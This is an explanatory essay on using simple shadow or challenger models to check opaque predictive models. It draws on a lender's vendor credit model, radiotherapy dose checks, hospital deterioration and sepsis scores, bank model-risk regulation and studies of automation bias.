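Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found the same problem in medical images. They trained 1,500 neural networks in sets of 50 whose members differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, the share of images on which the networks in a set did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one type of network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound, which had only 156 test images. Some images, notably chest X-rays, repeatedly got the same wrong label. Requiring up to ten networks to agree before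 accepting a diagnosis made the accepted diagnoses more accurate overall but could not catch these errors.

Agreement between two models is more informative when their errors are likely to have different sources. For example, a lender might check a vendor's model, trained on other lenders' loans, against a scorecard built from the lender's own repayment records. Agreement would then give some reassurance about the vendor's data. But if the scorecard was built to mimic the vendor's model, agreement would show only that it copied the model successfully.

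### When one error costs more than the other

Approving a loan that defaults usually costs a lender more than refusing one that would have been repaid. To account for this, the analysts need to know which model flagged each disputed loan and what happened to the loan. Suppose the 1,000 loans divide as follows.

| Flagged as a likely default by | Loans | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model only | 600 | 420 | 180 |
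| Scorecard only | 400 | 120 | 280 |

The vendor's model is still wrong about 300 of these loans (180 + 120) and the scorecard about 700. If a missed default costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, and refusing a good borrower counts as 1, the costs are:

- Following the vendor's model: 180 + 5 × 120 = 780
- Following the scorecard: 280 + 5 × 420 = 2,380
- Refusing every disputed loan: 180 + 280 = 460

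The cheapest of these rules is to refuse a loan if either model flags it, although this produces 460 errors, compared with 300 from the vendor's model alone. It costs less than following the vendor's model as long as a missed default costs more than about 2.3 times (280/120) as much as a wrong refusal.

Review also becomes harder to justify. If officers judge good and bad loans with the same accuracy r, their mistakes cost (1 − r) × (5 × 540 + 460), because 540 of the disputed loans defaulted and 460 did not. This cost falls below 460 only if officers are right more than about 85% of the time.

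A prison service may consider the opposite error worse. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* proposes giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, so a person counts as likely to reoffend only if every model predicts it. Compared with a simple model fitted without seeking similar error rates across groups, this reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not reoffend, but increased missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who did. Singh and Castillo argue that the prisoner should get the benefit of the doubt, because the prisoner is harmed by a false alarm and has little chance of contesting it. They acknowledge the harm to public safety.

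The same question of who bears the loss applies to the lender's rule. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan may lose a few hundred pounds in interest, while the applicant may lose a business.

### Acting before the cause is known

Acting automatically on a divergence is easiest to defend when the action only delays a decision and a mistake would be hard to undo. In *Comparison of dose calculated by an intensity modulated radiotherapy treatment planning system* (2003), Haslam, Bonta and colleagues compared planned radiation doses with an independent calculation for 507 treatments. The independent dose was 1.4% higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2%. They recommended that staff check and resolve any difference more than 3 percentage points from that average before treating the patient.

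This rule doesn't depend on either calculation being correct. It allows for the usual 1.4% gap and flags only unusual departures from it. If the differences followed a bell curve exactly, about 1.2% of treatments, or roughly 6 of the 507, would fall outside the limits. Delaying six treatments does little harm compared with a serious overdose.

More generally, if p is the chance that going ahead would be a mistake that the pause would prevent, a pause is worthwhile when:

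p × harm of the mistake > cost of the delay

If a wrong decision would do 1,000 times as much harm as a delay, a divergence is worth investigating whenever the probability that the opaque model is wrong exceeds 0.1%. Investigation is therefore justified even if nobody knows which model is wrong and the opaque one is probably right.

When waiting is dangerous, the same reasoning can justify acting immediately. If a hospital's shadow model flags a patient as deteriorating and the opaque model does not, a nurse can go to the bedside at once. An unnecessary visit takes a few minutes, and staff can find out afterwards why the models differed.

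The argument weakens as automatic actions become more frequent or last longer. A 2% limit would hold up every breast plan at the Tom Baker Cancer Centre, and physicists who see the same harmless alarm every time may stop taking it seriously. *Comparison of monitor unit calculations performed with a 3D computerized planning system* recommends a separate limit for each treatment site because the hand calculation leaves out more at some sites than at others. The lender might reasonably hold a large payment for a day while someone checks the income field. But if it suspended every disputed application from self-employed borrowers until it had settled the matter with the vendor, the delay would amount to a refusal for many of them.

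## How is a divergence investigated, and who decides?

The lender has good reason to investigate its 600 disputed loans to self-employed borrowers, but it may not, because an investigation takes analysts away from other work and might embarrass whoever bought the vendor's model. The lender is more likely to investigate, and to act on the result, if it has decided beforehand how large a gap is too large and who can restrict the model.

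### Setting the trigger

Analysts who set a threshold after seeing the gap can choose one that triggers or avoids an investigation, as they prefer. Suppose the lender compares the two models' decisions on new applications every quarter, and investigates if a group's disagreement rate exceeds the sum of the two models' noise floors by more than 5 percentage points. The floors for the self-employed were 6% and 9%, so their threshold is 20%, and their disagreement rate is 40%. For other borrowers, the threshold is 11% and the disagreement rate is 4.7%.

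The rule also needs a minimum number of applications. If the true rate among the self-employed were 15%, the observed rate would exceed 20% by chance in less than 1% of quarters with 300 applications, but in about 12% of quarters with 50, or roughly once every two years. For small groups, the lender can pool a year's applications.

Crossing a second, higher threshold can start temporary controls during the investigation. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2022), or PRA, which supervises UK banks' financial soundness, proposed something similar for models that perform worse than expected. Firms would set a maximum tolerance in advance and, once a model breached the defined triggers, use controls such as alternative models, heightened review and more frequent monitoring.

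### Checking the cheap explanations first

The lender checks inputs and code first because it can do so without anyone's permission. An analyst might take 30 disputed and 30 undisputed applications from self-employed people and compare each form with the record sent to the vendor. Typical findings include blank fields, monthly income in a field meant for annual income, and a software update on the date the gap appeared. The scorecard's inputs and code need the same checks, especially if it is kept in a spreadsheet.

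Next, the analysts compare how the vendor's model and the scorecard define a default and whose loans each was built on. If the definitions differ, they can refit a copy of the scorecard to the vendor's definition and see how many disputes disappear. They can use another copy to test the scorecard's limits, for example by adding a measure of seasonal income. The frozen version stays in use throughout so that the quarterly figures remain comparable.

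Outcomes for old loans are already on file, but it may take a year or more to learn whether recent borrowers will repay. The analysts question the supplier last because replies can be slow and the supplier may refuse to answer. By then they can ask a specific question, such as "Does your model treat a blank business-income field as zero?", which is more likely to get a useful reply than "Why does your model rate self-employed people as risky?"

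Suppose the analysts correct one possible cause at a time and count how many of the 600 disputes disappear. They have query access, so they can resubmit applications with the right income.

| Cause | Disputes | Vendor's model wrong | Vendor's model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank income field | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Different definitions of default | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Scorecard ignores seasonal income | 150 | 20 | 130 |
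| Unexplained | 240 | 50 | 190 |
| **Total** | **600** | **240** | **360** |

An analyst who stopped after finding the blank field would have had a convincing explanation for only a quarter of the disputes. The share attributed to each cause depends partly on which cause is checked first, because some borrowers have both a blank field and seasonal income. The analysts should also look for new disputes after each correction, since a correction can make the two models disagree on cases where they previously agreed.

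### Five possible conclusions

After an investigation, the lender can accept the difference, correct the shadow model, replace the opaque model, restrict its use or adjust its output. Different parts of the same divergence may call for different responses.

For the blank field, the lender should repair the data feed and restrict the use of the vendor's model until the repair works. In the meantime, asking applicants for the missing figure is better than following either model. The vendor's model flagged all 150 of these loans as likely defaults, while the scorecard was right about 120 of them. Following the scorecard would mean approving the 30 loans that defaulted, and following the vendor's model would mean refusing the 120 that did not. If a missed default costs five times as much as a wrong refusal, as before, the scorecard's errors cost as much as 150 wrong refusals, compared with 120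 for the vendor's model.

Because the definitions differ, the business has to decide which kind of default matters. If the lender cares only about loans it writes off, it can adjust the vendor's probabilities to match. The adjustment needs an expiry date in case the vendor changes its definition. Under the PRA's 2022 draft, exceptions for model use were likewise to be temporary and to have senior management's support.

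Seasonal income is the scorecard's problem. The analysts should add the missing input, test the new version on held-out loans and freeze it.

Nobody knows what caused the remaining 240 disputes. The vendor's model was right in 79% of them, so reviews by loan officers would reduce errors only if the officers were right more often than that. The lender can reasonably accept the model's decisions in such cases, record that the cause is unknown, and reopen the question if the model's accuracy on them falls. The lender would have a case for replacing the model if the vendor could not fix a serious fault and no restriction on its use contained the damage.

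### Someone with power to act

The analysts who built the scorecard should present the findings, but they and the manager who bought the vendor's model each have a stake in their own model looking good. It is better for the decision to be made by a named senior person outside both teams, such as the head of credit risk, who can stop use of the vendor's model for a group of borrowers without asking the sales department. The record of the decision should include the threshold, the checks, the conclusion, the reasons and a date for review.

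In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve, this depends on incentives, competence and influence, and validation staff should have explicit authority to escalate their findings. The regulators also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. In the lender's case, a branch manager will probably object when the vendor's model refuses a regular customer, but not when it approves a borrower whom the scorecard would have refused. Without a formal comparison, those approvals may get no scrutiny.

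Many firms still lack a set process for raising such challenges. According to the National Law Review, the FCA found that some had deployed AI tools before deciding how staff could escalate problems or contest decisions, and that adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA expects firms to have escalation triggers and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

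### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the 2011 guidance jointly. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter. It is perhaps the clearest official statement of what to do when a shadow model disagrees with the model it is checking. Under it, banks should investigate the sources and size of any discrepancies between a model and a benchmark, and whether they fall within the expected range. But "differences do not necessarily indicate that the model is in error", because the benchmark is only an alternative prediction. A close match is evidence for the model, though the regulators warned against taking too much comfort from it.

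A later Federal Reserve letter, SR 15-18, went further and called for benchmark or challenger models for all material portfolios, according to *Life Cycle of a Model*, a presentation by Szwejbka, a modelling executive at U.S. Bank. Under that letter, a benchmark that feeds into a firm's final estimates needs its own model risk management.

The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with much shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The table compares the two on the points that matter most for shadow models.

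| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies with a benchmark | Should trigger an investigation | No corresponding passage |
| Benchmarking | Part of ongoing monitoring | Sometimes more practical than evaluating a model's theory |
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
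| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance suits shadow models better in one respect. Banks often can't evaluate the theoretical construction of an opaque model they buy, and the Federal Reserve now accepts that benchmarking may be more practical in such cases. But the guidance doesn't cover what a bank should do when the benchmark's results differ from the model's.

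SR 26-2 creates no enforceable standard, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. Regulators can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A US bank's commitment to investigate divergences now depends more on its own written policy. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, adds that the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which leaves many smaller lenders to decide how much of it to apply.

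SR 26-2's exclusion of generative and agentic AI doesn't affect the lender's vendor, whose boosted trees are neither. Its definition of a model matters more, because it covers complex quantitative methods but leaves out simple arithmetic and rules without a statistical or economic theory behind them. A shadow model made of underwriters' rules therefore probably falls outside the guidance. A scorecard fitted by logistic regression has a statistical basis, but a bank might argue that a sum of four inputs isn't complex. Exempting the scorecard on those grounds would be unwise, since an error in it could lead analysts to look for faults that don't exist.

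### Later steps in the United States

In April, the US federal banking agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In September, they proposed new guidance on outside suppliers, with comments due by 16 November. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the detailed examples in the 2023 version had turned into checklists. The proposal would defer more to each bank's assessment of risk. A bank that wants answers from a supplier may therefore have to rely more on its contract and less on a regulator's list of questions.

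On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that covers the systems SR 26-2 had left out. It takes its title from the US government's new name for AI. In a footnote, the OCC confirms that the April principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. For generative and agentic AI, the framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

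The framework imposes no new requirements on banks, but parts of it would help any buyer of an opaque model. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026), it encourages banks to consider whether vendors must notify them of material changes and whether they have sufficient rights to test, restrict or terminate a system. The lender would need those rights to resubmit its 150 applications or to switch off the model for one group of borrowers.

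### Expectations in the UK and the EU

The final principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) apply to banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The regulator had consulted on applying them to a wider range of firms but narrowed the scope, according to its *PS6/23* (2023). A small lender without approved internal models is outside the scope, even if it relies on a vendor's model for every loan. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables nevertheless described the principles as a pragmatic basis for adopting AI.

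EU law requires banks that use internal credit ratings to compare predicted with actual default rates regularly, and to make comparisons with relevant external data, but it doesn't require a readable challenger model. For high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring of individuals, Article 14 of the AI Act calls for human overseers who can disregard or override an output and who are aware that people tend to rely on it too much. A shadow model could help overseers decide when to intervene, but a firm could also comply without one.

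### Supervisors, physicists and auditors

EU bank supervisors compare banks' internal models on a large scale. Article 78 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to apply these models to common portfolios and report the results. Suppose nine banks estimate the default risk of the same set of companies at between 1.8% and 2.4%, and a tenth estimates it at 0.9%. The tenth bank's supervisor must investigate why, and must take corrective action if it can clearly identify that the bank's approach underestimates its capital requirement for reasons other than real differences in risk.

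The directive also bars supervisors from making corrections that push banks towards a standard method, create the wrong incentives or cause herd behaviour. If the outlier adopted the average of its peers, the following year's comparison would look better but contain less information. Article 78 requires supervisors to pay attention to unusually low diversity as well as unusually high, so close agreement can also prompt questions, because it may hide a shared mistake.

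Radiotherapy clinics have much less time, because a physicist has to resolve any gap between the planning software and the independent calculation before the patient's treatment begins. In a 2021 report on such checks for modern treatments, Task Group 219 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine makes recommendations on action levels, the differences at which staff should step in. The group also covers how clinics should test the checking software before relying on it and at intervals afterwards.

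If the two dose calculations still differ after a check of the inputs, the clinic can deliver the planned beam to a measuring device and find out what dose the machine produces. The lender has no similarly quick way to test whether an applicant will repay, so it has to decide on weaker evidence and has more need of a review date.

Auditors go further than either group in treating a difference as an error. Under International Standard on Auditing 540, an auditor can test an uncertain figure in a company's accounts by developing an independent estimate or range. Suppose a bank has set aside £40 million for bad loans and the auditor's evidence supports a range of £46 million to £60 million. The misstatement is at least £6 million, the gap between the bank's figure and the nearest end of the range. If the bank had set aside £50 million, its figure would fall within the range and there would be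 no misstatement on this test.

The presumption against the bank is reasonable because the auditor must first gather enough evidence for every amount in the range. Merely having a scorecard doesn't justify the lender in making the same presumption against the vendor's model. Auditors can also qualify their opinion as a sanction if management refuses to correct a material misstatement. The lender's analysts can use a range too, by checking whether the vendor's prediction for an applicant falls within the spread of predictions from the ten refitted scorecards.

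### A comparison that binds automatically

Bank capital rules contain one comparison that leaves out the investigation. Regulators weight a bank's assets by risk to decide how much capital it needs. Large banks may calculate the weights with their own models, but there is also a standardised approach, a published set of rules that anyone can follow. A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026) describes how the final Basel III standards, the international rules for banks, use the standardised approach as a floor under the internal models. Once the floor is fully in force, the calculation is:

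risk-weighted assets = max(internal result, 72.5% × standardised result)

If the standardised result is €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a basic capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion. If its models give €80 billion, the floor has no effect. A floor of 72.5% rather than 100% allows for the possibility that the internal models may be better than the simple rules.

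Nobody has to decide whether the bank's models are wrong, so the bank can't delay the result by arguing about them. This helps when a model's owner gains from a low estimate and knows far more about the model than the supervisor does. But a bank with unusually safe loans has to hold capital against risks it doesn't have, and may find riskier loans more attractive as a result. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a model that badly understates the risk of one portfolio can go undetected if the models for other portfolios are cautious.

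The UK has postponed its version of the Basel standards to 1 January 2027, but the lender could adopt a floor of its own. For example, if the vendor's model put expected losses on the loan book below 70% of the scorecard's figure, the lender would use the 70% figure instead. This makes sense for reserves, where an excess costs a little and can be released later. It makes less sense for individual applications, because the lender would be refusing people based on a scorecard that is wrong in 70% of the cases where the two models disagree.

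### Do reviewers exercise judgement?

Every other arrangement here depends on a person who looks at the evidence and is willing to disagree with a machine. The OCC's framework requires this reviewer to have expertise, information, authority and the capacity to reject or halt what the system does, according to the National Law Review's summary. US regulators have also asked banks whether people remain involved in key decisions and how the banks would shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

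Experiments suggest that expertise helps people reject wrong suggestions from an AI system, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

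In three experiments reported in *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. Showing loan officers the scorecard's label may therefore make them more sceptical of the vendor's model without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The results were more promising when participants could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion.

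Evidence from courts is mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) drew on a randomised trial and found that seeing a risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the tool would have made those decisions worse. The studies used different tools and measures, so they don't contradict each other. Neither gives much support to the idea that an average reviewer will improve on an average model.

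Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when they were worse. If that holds for lending, officers should review the applications with a blank income field, because they can obtain a fact the vendor's model lacks. They should probably leave the 240 unexplained disputes alone unless tests show they can beat 79%.

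The lender can test this at little expense by having officers record their own judgement before they see either model's label. If the files include both disputed and undisputed applications, officers can't infer from a file's selection that the models disagreed on it. The undisputed files may also reveal errors that both models share. Once the loans mature, the lender can compare each officer's accuracy with that of the vendor's model and assign reviews to the most accurate officers. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance recommended tracking overrides in much the same way. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

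## What have comparisons found in hospitals, lending and language-model decisions?

### A rule about asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of US pneumonia patients to predict who would die. They hoped hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The best model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another model learned readable rules from the same records, and one rule was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

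Because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. This worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 20% of them would die with ordinary care but only 6% die with intensive care. The hospitals' records contain only the 6% death rate, so a model trained on those records correctly predicts that few asthma patients will die under current practice. If hospitals relied on that prediction to send 1,000 of these patients home, 200 or more might die instead of 60.

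The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they didn't know what similar patterns the network contained, so they decided against using it on patients.

People found this serious fault because they could read the simple model's rule and knew enough medicine to doubt it. Comparing the two models' predictions would probably not have revealed it. Both models were trained on the same outcomes, so both would probably have rated asthma patients as safe, and a low disagreement rate would have looked reassuring. The lender should likewise ask an experienced underwriter to read every line of its scorecard, even for borrowers on whom the two models give the same result.

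In a 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It ranked the patients by risk slightly better than a random forest (AUC 0.858 versus 0.846). Its plots again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could inspect and change each factor's contribution, so a hospital with this model might not have needed an opaque one.

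### Warning scores on hospital wards

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from the UK's Royal College of Physicians, gives points for abnormal vital signs, such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure, and a nurse can add them up by hand. The Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical records software, and produces a new score every 15 minutes. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not published the index's structure, parameters or training procedure.

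Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 adult hospital stays at seven Yale New Haven campuses between 2019 and 2023. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score, which happened in 16,693 stays (4.6%). To compare alerts, they set each score's threshold to catch about the same share of deteriorations as a NEWS score of 5. The table leaves out NEWS2, an updated version that performed almost the same as NEWS.

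| Score | Type | AUC | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary, boosted trees | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Public points score | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Public points score | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

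Epic's index flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. NEWS also had the higher AUC at all seven campuses. At a stricter threshold, the median warning time was eight hours for NEWS and one hour for Epic's index. Because NEWS predicted better, a hospital that ran both would have had good reason to question Epic's index, but the comparison didn't identify a fault in it.

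NEWS would have been an inadequate challenger to eCART. The two caught nearly the same number of deteriorations, but NEWS raised 101,246 false alarms and eCART 59,772. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 41,474 stays in which NEWS was wrong. Unlike NEWS, eCART includes recent trends, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that NEWS2, the standard score in NHS England, also produces many false positives. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results.

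The Yale comparison shares four of its nine authors, including Edelson, with *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025). Edelson is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART. Other teams should therefore check both eCART's lead and its competitors' weak results. In two earlier studies, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, Epic's index outperformed NEWS.

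The choice of outcome may explain some of the conflict. At Vanderbilt, deterioration included calls to a rapid response team, and Edelson and colleagues point out that staff may have made those calls because they had seen Epic's score. At Yale, the score could instead look less accurate than it was, because successful treatment after a high score makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. However, results were similar at campuses with and without mobile alerts, so this effect was probably not large.

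### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, like the lender's scorecard, so it was opaque to outsiders mainly because it was proprietary.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic and one of its customers had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021). At the alert threshold Wong, Otles and colleagues studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the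 flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

Part of the gap between the two sets of results comes from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but defines the onset of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical use.

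The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so they may learn nothing new from an alert triggered by the order. The model did no better than chance on data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Treatment had distorted the outcomes in the pneumonia records, but here it affected the model's inputs, and a clinician might have noticed the problem from a list of them.

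The Michigan researchers found these faults by checking the scores against outcomes and doctors' actions, without a simple model. Existing simple scores might have helped only a little. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) compared Epic's model with three of them on 60,507 admissions. Epic's model had the best balanced accuracy, which averages the share of sepsis cases it caught and the share of other patients it left unflagged. But two of the simple scores, SIRS and SOFA, turned positive earlier. A hospital could have used them to find patients whom Epic's model flagged late, but it would also have had to handle their less accurate alerts.

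### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, much as a shadow model would.

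The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was higher at every site. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, with the new version's AUC ranging from 0.80 to 0.90. If a hospital had kept the old version as a challenger, many of the disagreements would probably have been the old version's mistakes. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version to look for sepsis.

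The new version still produces many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If each score has to predict sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would need to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. A patient who stays for ten days receives about 960 scores. An evaluation by patient counts a single high score before the onset of sepsis as a success, even if it came days too early. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) criticises most validations for not being comprehensive. Hospitals should therefore compare a shadow model and a vendor's model by the same method.

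Comparisons should also use the same definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in and around Boston. They tested the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three official definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
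|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The AUC varied by 0.09 even though the scores and patients were identical. That is more than the 0.066 gap between eCART and NEWS at Yale. A hospital could easily choose the wrong model if it tested its shadow model under one definition and relied on a vendor's results under another.

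The mix of patients matters about as much. In 68% of these encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model's AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure partly reflects how well the model separates very ill people from those with minor complaints, which staff can usually do themselves. The model's AUC was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that often signals suspected sepsis. But the AUC did not fall when they used the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures as the cut-off, so how far the model is ahead of doctors depends on which order is taken as the sign that they suspect sepsis.

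### A regulator and a lender

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask whether a regulator should make lenders use simple models. In their analysis, the lender wants the most accurate predictions of repayment. The regulator also wants something else, such as similar scores for minority and other applicants, or a model that works well in a recession. The regulator can't understand the lender's full model and sees only a simple description of it, a linear regression of the scores on a few inputs. In shadow-model terms, this description is a mimic.

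The regulator can respond in two ways. It can allow only models simple enough to understand completely, which gives it full control but sacrifices accuracy. Or it can allow a complex model and set the weights that must appear in the simple description. Under the second policy, the lender's best response is:

final score = regulator's weights × described inputs + lender's remainder

The remainder is the part of the lender's preferred model that the description doesn't capture. If the description covers only past defaults, the regulator controls how past defaults affect the score on average, but the lender can still use home-equity loans as it likes.

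If the lender and regulator want different predictions for the same applicants, the regulator should prefer the second policy when:

error in describing the disagreement < error in describing the regulator's ideal score

Each side of the comparison is the smallest average squared error that a linear formula with a few inputs can achieve. A regulator's ideal score may depend on hundreds of details, while the regulator and lender disagree about only a few. In that case, banning complex models would remove a lot of useful detail to solve a narrow problem. Simple models are the better choice when the disagreement is very large or too complicated for a short description to capture.

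The inputs in the description matter too. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator does better with the inputs that best describe its disagreement with the lender than with those that best reproduce the scores overall. If the regulator is worried about a gap between groups, the most useful inputs are those that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict repayment. In the paper's data, the description that best reproduced the scores overall relied on signs of past trouble, such as the percentage of accounts on which a borrower had ever been late. The targeted description added the borrower's average credit limit and a measure of recent credit card use.

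### The credit-bureau test

The researchers tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 inputs to predict whether each person would default within two years. The simple one was a linear regression on five inputs. Neither model used minority status as an input. The researchers inferred it from names and addresses, and they used it to model the regulator's preferences, choose the inputs for the targeted description and measure the gap. In the table, the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

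| Policy | Approval gap, in percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no restriction | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
| Five-input model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general description | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted description | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With the targeted description, the approval gap almost disappeared, and the predictions were still more accurate than those of either simple model. The results were similar when the researchers allowed ten or twenty inputs.

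The test is less convincing as evidence against readable models in general. A logistic regression on all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0955, close to the 0.0934 of boosted trees. One using only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, lower than that of either five-input model. Most of the five-input models' extra error therefore came from discarding inputs rather than from giving up boosted trees. The researchers didn't test an additive model or a hand-built scorecard, either of which might have kept more of the information in readable form. But a formula with 518 weights is hard to read, so the trade-off they describe is real.

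Their second test concerned a recession. They assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones. The regulator cared only about bad times, while the lender gave bad times a weight of 20%. The targeted description reduced the complex model's error in bad times from 0.178 to 0.156 but raised it in good times from 0.093 to 0.125. With the lender's weights, the average error was then 0.131, which was better than the 0.142 from the regulator's preferred simple model but worse than the 0.123 from the simple model the lender would choose. The paper's claim that both sides gain from a complex model therefore holds in this test only if the regulator would otherwise dictate which simple model the lender uses.

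### What the lending result means for a simple check

The main drawback in this analysis arises because simple models make the decisions. A shadow model doesn't make decisions, so the lender can keep the accuracy of the vendor's model and use a scorecard to question its results. In this respect, the analysis supports using a simple model as a check.

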